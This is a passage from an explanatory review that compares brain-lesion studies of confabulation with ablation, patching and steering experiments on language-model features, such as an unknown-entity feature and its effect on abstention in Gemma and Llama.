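In *'Overdue' debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (Askham, 2026), a news report on the dispute, Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox of Harvard reply that the technique's supporters already test for specificity by comparing a symptom's lesions with lesions that cause other symptoms. They also say that a reanalysis of their data supported the method. Van den Heuvel does not think extra tests can fix a procedure that derives every map from the same table. František Váša, a neuroimaging researcher at King's College London, takes a position between the two, and points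 to a 2020 study in which the technique failed to predict behavioural deficits after stroke.

Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proposed a stricter test in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*. They moved the lesions to random positions 10,000 times, preserving each lesion's size and shape and the amount of overlap between lesions. They then checked whether the real lesions shared more connections with a region than the relocated ones did. For amnesia, parts of the cingulate cortex and the hippocampus passed the test. No region passed for migraine, which had only 11 lesions, or for a mixture of lesions from different disorders, for which none should pass.

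This shows that some maps contain information about the symptom, but not that most do. Van den Heuvel and colleagues had compared 78 maps with maps from random lesions and found no significant difference for 70 of them. Cui's group did not include confabulation in the ten conditions it studied, so the confabulation map still needs this test.

Even a map that passes this test may reflect where the arteries run. Random relocation can put a lesion almost anywhere, whereas a burst aneurysm damages only certain places. Real lesions could therefore share more connections than relocated ones just because they have a common cause. Cui and colleagues also recommend comparing related symptoms directly, and the confabulation study did this with amnesia and delusions. The most useful comparison would be with patients who had a rupture of the same artery and developed amnesia but did not confabulate.

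### Choosing one feature from thousands

Ablation in a language model avoids the arterial problem, because a researcher can remove one feature and leave its neighbours in place, or remove the neighbours and leave the feature. In the invented example, this would be like damaging B alone in any number of patients. But the researcher first has to decide what to ablate, usually by scoring thousands of features and choosing those with the highest scores.

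The best score can be high by luck. Imagine an SAE with 16,000 unrelated features, each of which fires on a random half of all names. A researcher scores them on 20 known and 20 unknown names, using the separation score that Ferrando and colleagues used for entity features. Chance differences have a standard deviation of

√(0.25/20 + 0.25/20) ≈ 0.16

The largest of 16,000 random values is typically about four standard deviations above the average, so the top feature would score about 0.6 even though no feature separates known names from unknown ones. With 500 names of each kind, the top score would be only about 0.13. Ferrando's group used thousands of names and required a feature to work on four types of entity, so luck is unlikely to explain their results.

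A feature that separates two groups well may still have little effect on the output, as with the detecting directions in Gemma. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied how GPT-2 small, an early and much smaller language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to". The correct answer is the name that has appeared only once, in this case Mary. Munigety trained an SAE on a late layer and found 15 features that each responded strongly when a particular name was the correct answer.

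Ablating such a feature reduced the model's preference for the correct name by about 0.7 logits, compared with an average preference of 3.73. With all 15 ablated at once, the model was still correct on 98% of prompts. More selective features also tended to have weaker effects, with a correlation of −0.56. This correlation comes from a small set of features in one small model, but it is a reason not to assume that the most selective feature is the most important one.

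Some features that appear to match a concept have no effect when ablated. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) audited SAEs trained on a toy model whose true features are known. For each of the 22 features that the model represented well, Bal found the SAE feature with the closest direction. Following common practice, Bal counted a cosine of at least 0.90 as a match. Bal then checked whether the matching SAE feature ever fired when the true feature was present.

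In a well-trained SAE, all 22 true features had a successful match, but two of the matches never fired. In a deliberately poor SAE, 18 features had a successful match, and three of those matches never fired. The paper's abstract reports a much higher rate, up to 77%, from an earlier run in which 17 of 22 matches never fired, but that count includes matches below the 0.90 threshold.

The two failures in the good SAE had cosines above 0.999. They arose because the toy model had stored two features in opposite directions along the same line. The SAE learned only one feature for that line, and SAE activations cannot be negative. The learned feature therefore fired for one of the true features and never for the other, although its direction matched both almost perfectly apart from the sign. Ablating it when only the undetected feature was present changed nothing, because its activation was already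 zero.

Bal also tested a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts. Only seven were successfully matched to a feature, and one of the matched features never fired. Seven matches are too few to estimate how common the problem is in real models. The entity features in Gemma avoid this failure because Ferrando's group chose them by how often they fired on names. Munigety's result is more relevant to the entity features because it concerns features that do fire.

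### Features that depend on the training seed

An SAE's features can also depend on its random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in this seed. They matched each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other and counted the two as shared if they were similar enough in both what activated them and what they added to the reconstruction. The SAEs shared 42% of their features for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, where the SAEs were larger, with about 131,000 features each.

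Many features without a counterpart in the other SAE still had a clear interpretation. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its nearest match fired on characters inside longer words. A researcher who looked at only the first SAE might reasonably think the model has a dedicated unit for such citations. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up a model's activity but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

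Larger SAEs shared fewer features, and longer training increased the overlap. An older design produced more stable features than the newer TopK design, which allows a fixed number of features to be active at once. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for Gemma 2, started from the same seed. Ferrando and colleagues took their SAEs for Gemma from this collection, so the collection cannot be used to test whether their entity features would reappear with a different seed.

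Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give some reason for optimism in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared, on average, in about 75% of the other SAEs, though most features reappeared in nearly all of them or almost none. The unstable features fired less often and tended to respond to superficial patterns such as punctuation and word fragments. Removing them harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable features, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones.

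The unstable features also covered much the same part of the activation space in every SAE, but each SAE divided it differently. If a function depends on a region like this, ablating one feature removes a piece whose boundaries are partly arbitrary, so it would be better to ablate all the directions that the unstable features cover.

A feature that reappears with a similar direction may still have a different effect. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this by ablating a feature, then separately ablating its closest counterpart from another seed, and comparing the changes in the model's output:

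error = |second change − first change|² / |first change|²

A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. For example, a second ablation that changed the output in exactly the same way but half as much would barely pass. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the SAE. No pairs passed when Li matched features at random. One reason for the failures is that two features can add the same direction while responding to different parts of the input.

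Li studied models that process images, so these percentages may not apply to language models, but the test would transfer easily. Researchers could train several SAEs on the same layer of Gemma, choose the best unknown-entity feature from each by the same method, and ablate each feature separately. If abstention fell by a similar amount every time, the result would be unlikely to depend on one arbitrary decomposition.

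### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Even a reliable intervention may not reveal where the model normally does something. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, gave an early demonstration of this with 652 facts known to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They used a method called causal tracing to estimate where the model held each fact. In one example, the model completed a sentence about the location of the Space Needle with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the tokens for "Space Needle" reduced this to 0.001. The researchers then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the lost probability returned:

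tracing effect = (restored − noised) / (original − noised)

If restoring those layers raised the probability to 0.462, the effect would be 0.461/0.922 = 0.5. A large effect suggests that the restored layers contain information about the fact.

They then used ROME, a method that changes the weights of one MLP layer, to replace each fact with a false one. If facts are easiest to change where the model stores them, edits should work best in layers with large tracing effects. At layer 6, which ROME normally edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, a weak relationship in the opposite direction. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

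Part of the reason is that the edits nearly always worked. ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for the tracing effect to explain. But this also supports the main conclusion, because researchers could overwrite a fact by editing almost any layer, including layers where tracing found little sign of it. When Hase and colleagues designed an editing task to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible, the tracing effect became somewhat informative. Even then, choosing an early or middle layer worked better than relying on the tracing effect.

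If adding the unknown-entity direction at a middle layer makes Gemma abstain, researchers can control abstention from that layer, but the model may normally make the decision somewhere else. Similarly, glasses correct short sight by bending light before it reaches the eye, although the fault is in the eye itself. The weight edit by Ferrando's group removed the direction from every layer at once, so it is better evidence of which direction matters than of where in the model that direction has its effect.

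## How the form of the intervention changes the result

After choosing a feature and a layer, researchers must decide what value will replace the feature's normal one. They can set the feature to zero, to its average or to its value on another input, or they can push it well beyond its normal range. This choice can determine whether the feature looks essential or irrelevant.

### Zero, the average or another input's value

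Let *a*(*x*) be the activation of a feature, or the output of a larger component such as an attention head, when the model reads input *x*. The three common kinds of ablation replace it as follows:

zero ablation: *a*(*x*) → 0

mean ablation: *a*(*x*) → the average of *a* over many inputs

resample ablation: *a*(*x*) → *a*(*x*′), where *x*′ is a different input, chosen at random

After any of these edits, the component no longer carries information about *x*. Steering instead adds a fixed amount to the existing value. If a feature was higher for Batkin than for Jordan, it is still higher for Batkin after steering, though both values may now be far outside the natural range.

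*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that zero is an arbitrary value to use in ablation. If a head's output along some direction always lies between 8 and 12 during training, setting it to 0 could disrupt later layers in ways unrelated to the information the head carried. Mean ablation would set the value to about 10, which removes the differences between inputs but keeps what they have in common. If the inputs are all questions about basketball players, the average still indicates basketball.

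An average activation can also be unnatural. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that mean ablation inserts the average activation, whereas resample ablation averages the effects of many different activations. Suppose a feature is 10 on half of all names and 0 on the rest, and the model abstains whenever the feature exceeds 6. Mean ablation sets the feature to 5, a value it never normally takes, so the model never abstains. With resample ablation, the model abstains half the time.

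Most SAE features are usually zero, so zeroing one is less likely to put the model in an unfamiliar state than zeroing a whole head, but it can still give later layers false information. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the known-answer features are inactive when a name is unfamiliar. Zeroing them on a question about Jordan would delete the information that his name is familiar and also make the model's state resemble the one it has for an unfamiliar name.

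Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this second effect spoofing and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of information about the input. Spoofing can make a model treat one input as another. It can also create a combination of activations that no training input produced, which may make later activations incoherent. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson searched for the constant value that did the least harm to the model's output. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences that require it to identify who received a gift. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much harm as zero, 33.0% as much as the average and 17.7% as much as values from other inputs. All four edits deleted everything the component carried about the particular sentence, so the extra harm came from the inserted values. A deficit after zero ablation may therefore result mostly from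 inserting the zero, rather than from losing the component's information.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Researchers can make a more precise edit with activation patching, which copies activations from one chosen input to another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example of "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", which a model completes with "Rome" and "Paris". Researchers save some activations from the Louvre prompt and write them over the corresponding ones in the Colosseum prompt. If the model no longer answers "Rome", the overwritten activations were necessary for that answer. If it now answers "Paris", the copied activations were sufficient to produce that answer in the Colosseum prompt.

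Both conclusions depend on the pair of prompts. A component that encodes that the sentence is in English, or that it is about a landmark, has much the same value for both prompts, so swapping it changes nothing even if the model could not answer without it.

A component can also be necessary without being sufficient, or the reverse. Suppose component C is active only if A and B both are. Disabling A stops C, so A is necessary, but activating A alone doesn't activate C. If C needs only one of the two, activating A is enough, but disabling it doesn't stop C while B is still active. A researcher who only disables components, or only activates them, will miss components in one of these arrangements.

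Zero and mean ablation test only whether a component is necessary, and zero ablation can exaggerate that necessity through spoofing. Steering along a direction beyond its natural range establishes neither necessity nor sufficiency. It shows that researchers can control the behaviour through that direction, but the behaviour may never depend on it when the model runs normally.

### Edits that open unused routes

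Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, showed early on how much the result depends on such choices. They compared two ways of corrupting a prompt before restoring parts of it. The first adds random noise to the subject's tokens, as causal tracing does, a method Hase and colleagues later found to be a poor guide to where facts can be edited. The second replaces the subject with a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. In GPT-2 XL, adding noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, which suggested that the model recalls facts there. Replacing the subject produced a much weaker peak. Across their tests, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

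On the gift sentences, the two methods picked out different attention heads in GPT-2 small. By some measures, a head that normally helps with the task appeared harmful under the noise method. Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise puts the model into states it was not trained for and breaks its usual mechanisms, though they called their evidence tentative.

An edit can also succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described how copying a value along a single direction can activate a dormant pathway, one that could change the output but that the model does not use on the inputs in question. They combined two perpendicular directions:

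*v* = (*v*₁ + *v*₂)/√2

The two inputs differ in their position along *v*₁, which has no effect on later layers. The output depends on position along *v*₂, which is the same for both inputs. Suppose input A has positions (4, 0) along *v*₁ and *v*₂, and input B has positions (0, 0). Let *v* be the unit vector halfway between *v*₁ and *v*₂, so that A is at 4/√2 along *v* and B is at 0. Copying A's value along *v* into B adds (4/√2)*v* to B, which moves it to (2, 2). The output changes because B's position along *v*₂ is now 2 instead of 0. The model never used *v* to distinguish A from B, but the changed output makes it look as if *v* encodes the difference.

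Makelov and colleagues found such directions in GPT-2 small, in an MLP layer that contributed almost nothing to the task. They also argued that a fact edit can work in the same way, which would explain why Hase and colleagues could overwrite facts in layers that did not seem to store them. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that good explanations can meet the technical definition of an illusion, and that the examples were artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

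An intervention can put a model in an unnatural state even when every value stays within its natural range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example. If a model's natural states fill a circle of radius *r*, then (*r*, 0) and (0, *r*) are both natural. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (*r*, *r*), which never occurs naturally because it is *r*√2 from the centre, outside the circle. They also found that several common kinds of intervention move activations away from their natural distribution. This shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if it activates a hidden pathway.

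In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) investigated how often edits succeed through hidden pathways. In four language models, they planted pathways that were inactive on every test prompt, then trained directions to change the model's choice between "he" and "she". When the planted pathways drove individual neurons outside their usual range, 81% to 100% of the successful edits relied mainly on those pathways rather than on the model's own mechanism. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful edits of the standard kinds relied on neurons outside their usual range.

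The low figure is only partly reassuring. When Liu and Chen applied the same check to planted pathways in which each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the check caught at most 2.6% of the misleading successes. They also did not test abstention.

### The unknown-entity feature at natural values

Ferrando and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B with the unknown-entity feature so strongly that the effect could have come from a mechanism the model does not normally use. Che and Li therefore tested the same feature at values it takes on ordinary questions.

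They first reproduced the steering effect, which raised abstention from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown entities. They had another language model classify the replies, after checking its labels against those of two people. Searching for stock phrases, as Ferrando's group had done, would have put the abstention rate under steering at 92%, so part of the "near-universal" abstention in the original study may come from how it was counted.

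On 400 new questions, Che and Li set the feature to one of two values at the last token of the name only. The first, 15.5, is near the top of the feature's normal range. The second, 117.8, is the level that steering reaches, far above the highest activation on these questions without an edit, 31.7. The model abstained on 37.0% of questions with no edit, 38.5% at 15.5 and 49.0% at 117.8. The increase at 15.5 was 1.5 points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2).

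Steering at this one token added only 12 points, even at the extreme value, compared with 46 when the researchers steered from the name to the end of the prompt. Much of the published effect seems to depend on steering the later tokens as well, where the feature's direction may affect the reply without involving the name.

The next test used pairs of questions of the same type, one about a known entity (*c*₀) and one about an unknown entity (*c*₁). Let *Z*₀ and *Z*₁ be the feature's natural values on those questions, and let *Y*(*c*, *z*) be the rate of abstention on question *c* when the feature has value *z*. The natural contrast is the difference that the feature is supposed to explain:

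Δ = *Y*(*c*₁, *Z*₁) − *Y*(*c*₀, *Z*₀)

Installation copies the unknown entity's value into the question about the known one. Removal does the reverse. Che and Li express both as fractions of the natural contrast, averaged over pairs:

installation = [*Y*(*c*₀, *Z*₁) − *Y*(*c*₀, *Z*₀)] / Δ

removal = [*Y*(*c*₁, *Z*₁) − *Y*(*c*₁, *Z*₀)] / Δ

An installation score of 1 would mean that the feature's natural value is enough to reproduce the whole difference. A removal score of 1 would mean that the difference disappears without that value.

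A third test, downstream rescue, starts with an edit at an earlier layer that changes the feature and reduces abstention. The researchers leave that edit in place and restore only the feature to its natural value at the later layer. If *Y*ᵤ is the rate after the early edit and *Y*ᵣ the rate after the restoration, then

rescue = (*Y*ᵣ − *Y*ᵤ) / (*Y*(*c*₁, *Z*₁) − *Y*ᵤ)

This is the share of the lost abstention that returns. A high score suggests that the early edit acted through the feature.

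Gemma abstained on 45 of 148 questions about known entities and 86 of the matching questions about unknown ones, a difference of 27.7 percentage points. Installing the unknown-entity feature's value raised abstention by 3.4 points, or 0.12 of that difference, and removing it lowered abstention by 2.0 points, or 0.07. For the known-entity feature, the corresponding fractions were 0.05 for installing and 0.20 for removing. None of these effects was clearly different from zero.

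Installation turned 13 answers into abstentions and 8 abstentions into answers. These changes mostly cancelled out, which left small averages. Work on other features suggests that this kind of inconsistency is common. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed SAE features from Gemma 2 2B in many contexts and found that few features changed the output in the same direction each time. A feature can affect individual outputs even if strengthening it does not reliably produce more of one behaviour.

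Che and Li also tested the known-entity feature with pairs of questions that used a common and a rare name for the same thing, such as *Battlefield Play4Free* and "BFP4F". Across 500 pairs, Gemma's accuracy averaged 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the entire residual stream vector from the common name to the rare one raised accuracy by 10.6 points, so the useful information was at that token and layer. Copying only the known-entity feature's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points, so this feature did not carry that information.

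### Opposite patterns in Llama and Gemma

A single SAE feature may capture only part of how a model represents familiarity, so Che and Li computed a direction in both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B from the difference between average activations for known and unknown names. They ran all three tests on this direction.

Llama abstained on 30.00% of 400 questions about known entities and 74.75% of the matching questions about unknown ones, a gap of 44.75 points. Setting the direction to its value for the unknown entity raised abstention on the known entities to 70.00%, an increase of 40 points, or about 89% of the gap. Removing the direction lowered abstention on the unknown entities only to 71.75%, a fall of 3 points, or about 7% of the gap. The direction's natural value for unknown entities is therefore nearly enough to make Llama abstain at the usual rate for those entities, but Llama abstains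 on them almost as often without it.

In the rescue test, an edit three layers earlier reduced abstention from 74.75% to 62.25%. Restoring the direction raised it to 65.50%, recovering 3.25 of the 12.5 percentage points lost, or 26%. Most of the early edit's effect evidently reached the reply by a route other than this direction.

Gemma showed the opposite pattern. Removal eliminated 0.61 of its natural contrast, while installation reproduced only 0.27.

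| What the researchers edited | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 | not tested |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma | 0.05 | 0.20 | not tested |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Grammatical-agreement features, Pythia | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The asymmetries look like the two arrangements that Heimersheim and Nanda describe. In Llama, either this direction or another signal may be enough to make the model abstain, whereas Gemma may need both. The same wiring could also produce both patterns if Llama had a lower threshold for abstaining than Gemma. Suppose that an unknown name adds 3 units of support for abstaining along this direction and 3 more by other routes, and that a known name adds none. If Llama abstains at 2 units, adding the direction's 3 units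 to a known name makes it abstain, and removing them from an unknown name leaves 3, so it still abstains. If Gemma needs 5 units, adding 3 to a known name is not enough, and removing 3 from an unknown name stops it from abstaining. Later parts of Llama may also compensate when the direction is missing.

The last row of the table shows that a set of features can pass all the tests. Earlier researchers had identified 147 SAE features across six layers of Pythia 70M, a very small model, that help it choose between forms such as "is" and "are" after phrases such as "the nurse" and "the nurses". Che and Li tested these features together, on nouns not used to find them. Installation and removal each accounted for about 0.95 of the difference between singular and plural, and random sets of features had much smaller effects.

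This makes it unlikely that the entity features scored low only because nothing could pass the tests. However, the comparison is uneven, because it sets 147 features in six layers against one feature in one layer. It also measures a preference between two verb forms, which is much simpler than deciding to abstain in a written reply.

### What a weak result leaves open

Che and Li say that a weak score limits the evidence for a particular claim but does not rule out other causal roles for the feature. It is especially hard to show that the model does not use a feature. The removal test misses this use when several components carry the same information, and the rescue test misses it when several components are needed together. Che and Li therefore measure use by the higher of the two scores. They did not run the rescue test on the two published features, so they can give only a minimum for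 those.

The small number of pairs adds to the uncertainty. The 95% interval for installing the unknown-entity feature runs from −0.10 to 0.34, so the feature's natural value might account for none of the contrast or as much as a third of it.

Where researchers make an edit also matters. As a check on their tests, Che and Li used a direction that controls whether Gemma follows an instruction to refuse. Setting it at one token to its typical value for refusals raised refusal by 29 points, so an edit within the natural range can have a large effect. Removing it at one layer and token lowered refusal by only 6 points, whereas ablating it at every layer and token lowered refusal by 45. Ferrando and colleagues had prevented every layer from writing along the unknown-entity direction, and abstention fell sharply. Che and Li found only a weak effect when they removed the unknown-entity feature,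 but this does not contradict the earlier result, because they changed the feature at one layer and only on the name.

How researchers write a value into the model can also change the result. Changing the agreement features along their own SAE directions gave an installation score of 0.95 and a rescue score of 0.88. A second method brought the SAE activations almost exactly to the requested values, but the scores fell to 0.80 and 0.56. Later layers read the residual stream, not the SAE's output, so an edit that brings the SAE activations closer to their targets can be less accurate for the model.

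Makelov and colleagues argue that edits to the residual stream, where Che and Li worked, are less prone to activating dormant pathways than edits inside MLP layers. Che and Li still acknowledge the problem in the circle example, that a natural value for one feature can produce an unnatural state overall. Llama's 0.89 is therefore good evidence that this value can produce abstention at this site, but it does not guarantee that the model itself produces abstention in the same way.

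### Lesions as a form of removal

A lesion is most like zero ablation, because destroyed tissue sends no signals. It is permanent and affects everything the person does, whereas Che and Li's removal affected one token of one question. Nobody controls how much tissue a lesion destroys, so lesion studies have no equivalent of comparing 15.5 with 117.8.

In the brain, the exact counterpart of Che and Li's removal would be to replace the response to an outdated memory with the response to a current one. If Schnider is right, some lesions may come close to doing this. He proposes that certain orbitofrontal neurons, which fire when an expected reward fails to arrive, also mark memories that do not belong to the present. If these neurons are normally quiet when a memory is current, destroying them gives the rest of the brain the same input for an outdated memory as it normally gets for a current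 one. The psychiatrist's memory of having patients to see would then feel like a present duty. In Li and Janson's terms this is spoofing, and it would explain why patients are convinced rather than unsure.

The neurons might instead fire steadily and signal by changing their rate. They would then never be silent in a healthy brain, and some of the symptoms could be a reaction to the silence. A map of the damage looks the same in both cases, so researchers cannot use it to determine which kind of ablation the injury was.

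### Levodopa and a hard memory test

Drugs allow something closer to a controlled edit. When an expected reward fails to arrive, some neurons that release dopamine briefly fire less. Schnider reasoned that if this dip helps to mark a memory as out of date, raising dopamine should impair the filter. *Dopaminergic modulation of rapid reality adaptation in thinking* (Schnider, Guggisberg and colleagues, 2010) tested this with levodopa, which the brain converts to dopamine. Healthy subjects did a difficult version of the recognition task in three sessions, taking levodopa in one, a placebo in another and risperidone, which blocks dopamine's action, in a third. The order was random, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which they had taken.

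Subjects gave more false positives on levodopa than on risperidone, while their overall memory performance and reaction times did not differ. Confabulating patients show the same pattern of errors. Because the reported difference is between the two drugs, part of it could come from risperidone reducing errors rather than levodopa adding them.

In *Pharmacological Enhancement of Dopamine Neurotransmission Does Not Affect Illusory Pattern Perception*, people were no more likely to report objects in images of pure noise on levodopa than on placebo, so the drug does not simply make people say "yes" more often. The relation between dopamine and false memories is not simple, however. Guarnieri, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Sulpiride on True and False Memories of Thematically Related Pictures*, gave 24 healthy volunteers a placebo or sulpiride, which blocks one type of dopamine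 receptor. The sulpiride group falsely recognised more pictures and words, although its memory for the ones it had studied was no worse. Sulpiride blocks dopamine's action and levodopa increases its supply, so the results seem to conflict, but Guarnieri's false memories came from material that resembled what people had studied, whereas Schnider's task uses identical pictures from an earlier run.

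Giving levodopa resembles steering more than removal, because the experimenter chooses the dose and the effect wears off. But the drug reaches many parts of the brain at once, and the experimenter did not set dopamine to a level recorded while the subject judged a particular picture. The experiment is therefore evidence that dopamine can influence this kind of judgement. It does not establish that the filter normally works by changes in dopamine, or that patients with orbitofrontal damage have too much of it.

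Levodopa has also had an effect a little like rescue. *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* describes a patient, KD, whose brain damage had left him apathetic and indifferent to rewards. An hour after one dose, he made many more of the early eye movements that earned rewards, while the same dose had no significant effect on healthy people. As in Che and Li's test, the behaviour partly returned even though the lesion remained. However, Che and Li restored one feature to its value before their edit, whereas the drug raised dopamine generally, so KD's recovery does not show which signal the lesion had interrupted.

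### Why installation has no clear counterpart

To install a value in Schnider's recognition task, an experimenter would record how the filter responds to a picture from the earlier run, then reproduce that response while the person looks at a picture that had appeared in the current run. If the filter's signal is sufficient, the person should reject a correct memory as out of date.

A lesion only takes activity away, whereas drugs and weak electric currents applied to the scalp can increase it. A clinical trial listing from Veeva reports that such currents changed how well healthy volunteers and patients performed on tests of reality monitoring. But neither drugs nor currents reproduce the pattern of activity that a group of neurons had at a particular moment. A pattern recorded in one person would also be hard to use in another, since no two brains match neuron for neuron, whereas every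 copy of Llama has the same weights.

Lesion studies therefore provide much better evidence about what a function needs than about what is enough to produce it. A researcher with only that kind of evidence would have judged the Llama direction almost irrelevant to abstention, because removing it eliminated only 3 of the 44.75 points.

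## Redundancy, compensation and effects away from the damage

Removing the known–unknown direction barely reduced how often Llama abstained on questions about unknown entities, although copying its value into questions about known ones made the model abstain on most of them. Another part of the model may have carried the same signal, or later layers may have compensated for the loss. Brains can also compensate for damage, but usually over weeks rather than within a single answer. Damage can also stop healthy tissue from working, which makes the damaged part look more important than it was.

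### Two components and one decision

Suppose components A and B each output 1 when a name is unknown and 0 when it is known. The model abstains if the two outputs add up to at least 1. An unknown name gives a total of 2, so removing either component leaves 1 and the model still abstains. Removing both leaves 0, so the model answers. Restoring A alone then makes the model abstain again.

A second model abstains only if the total reaches 2. Removing either component stops it from abstaining, and restoring only one after removing both does not make it abstain again.

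| State of the model | Threshold of 1 | Threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both components working | abstains | abstains |
| A removed | abstains | answers |
| B removed | abstains | answers |
| Both removed | answers | answers |
| Both removed, then A restored | abstains | answers |

The last row is the same state as "B removed", but it is compared with a different state to show what A contributes when B is missing. In the first model, A makes no difference while B is working, but the result depends entirely on A once B is gone.

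A researcher who ablates one component at a time will misread both models. In the first, neither ablation has any effect, so both components seem unused, although together they produce all the abstention. In the second, each ablation eliminates abstention, so each component looks like the site of the decision to abstain, although that decision depends on the total. Removing an earlier component that supplies A with information about the name would also eliminate abstention.

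One can tell the two models apart by comparing the joint effect with the separate ones:

interaction = effect of removing both − (effect of removing A + effect of removing B)

If a complete loss of abstention counts as 1, the interaction is 1 − (0 + 0) = 1 in the first model and 1 − (1 + 1) = −1 in the second. A positive value suggests that either component can support abstention without the other, while a negative value suggests that abstention requires both.

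### Intact regions that stop working

After a stroke, intact brain regions can lose function because they are connected to the damaged area. The neurologist Constantin von Monakow called this diaschisis. According to *A Discussion of a Case of Paradoxical Ipsilateral Hemiparesis*, he discussed the idea in 1897 and first used the word in 1902. He thought the lost functions would return by themselves after less severe injuries, as the diaschisis wore off.

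The affected area can be much larger than the injury. *Compensatory Relearning Following Stroke*, a review of research on rodents, cites a study in which, at a late stage, the area of cortex with reduced metabolism was still about 13 times larger than the stroke. In another study, the thalamus of rats with small strokes was normally active at rest but did not respond properly to stimulation, so a scan at rest would have missed the problem.

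Diaschisis violates the locality assumption, and it could mislead researchers about confabulation in two ways. Damage to the thalamus might depress activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, so a patient with no visible frontal damage could still have a frontal problem. Some apparent counterexamples to the dual-lesion hypothesis may be patients like this. Orbitofrontal damage might also depress activity in another region that performs the function Schnider attributes to the orbitofrontal cortex.

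How often either happens is unclear. Estimates of how common diaschisis is after stroke vary widely, which *Prevalence and Imaging Correlates of Cerebral Diaschisis After Ischemic Stroke* attributes to differences in patients, timing, scanning methods and definitions. Much of the research is also on strokes, as *Mapping the Landscape of Diaschisis in Traumatic Brain Injury* notes, but behaviourally spontaneous confabulation often follows a head injury or a burst aneurysm.

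### Recovery and treatment

In the weeks and months after a brain injury, surviving neurons can form new connections, other regions can take over some of the lost functions, and patients can learn new strategies. This reorganisation threatens the assumption of subtractivity, because the patient's brain is no longer just the old system minus a part. It also makes it hard to choose when to test a patient. Diaschisis is likely to be greatest soon after the injury, but waiting for it to fade gives the brain more time to reorganise.

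Patients who confuse reality often recover. Schnider reports that, in individual patients, regaining the ability to reject pictures that had not yet appeared in the current run predicted that they would become oriented again and stop confabulating. This is better evidence for the reality filter than a difference between group averages because the two abilities returned together in the same people, although a general improvement could still have produced both.

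Recovery also complicates the claim that the damaged tissue normally does the filtering. Destroyed cortex does not grow back, so when the ability returns, surviving parts of the orbitofrontal cortex may have started working again as diaschisis faded, or other regions may have taken over. The recognition task shows that the ability has returned, but not which tissue now provides it.

Triviño and colleagues tested a treatment in a study of 20 patients who had confabulated for at least three months without improvement. Ten received nine sessions over three weeks, and the other ten spent those weeks on a waiting list. In each session, patients learned 12 items, such as pictures of objects, news stories or events in their own lives. They recalled the items immediately and again after ten minutes. The therapist then corrected every error and showed the original material again. She also told patients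 to think before answering and to give no answer rather than guess.

The researchers measured the effect in three sessions without feedback, held before and after the three weeks with different material. These were the average scores:

| Group | Confabulations | Correct responses | Non-responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment, before | 30.0 | 22.0 | 26.3 |
| Treatment, after | 8.1 | 42.6 | 22.3 |
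| Waiting list, before | 29.9 | 20.9 | 29.5 |
| Waiting list, after | 35.5 | 22.0 | 19.2 |

Five patients on the waiting list later completed the treatment and then averaged 11.0 confabulations. The other five left hospital too early to do so. Relatives of treated patients reported fewer arguments and less need for supervision at home.

After treatment, non-responses fell slightly and correct responses nearly doubled. Non-responses should have risen if patients had only learned to keep quiet when unsure. Triviño and colleagues infer that the fault lies early in retrieval, perhaps in selective attention or in detecting conflict, and that later, deliberate checking is preserved. The averages don't establish this, because some confabulations may have become non-responses while a similar number of earlier non-responses became correct answers. The therapist had also urged patients to pay closer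 attention to the material, so they may have learned it better.

The trial was small and not randomized. The researchers first alternated patients between the groups, roughly in order of referral, and later assigned them by where they lived. The therapist knew who was receiving treatment, and patients on the waiting list had no comparable sessions. Even so, the difference between the groups was large, and patients on the waiting list showed no sign of recovering on their own.

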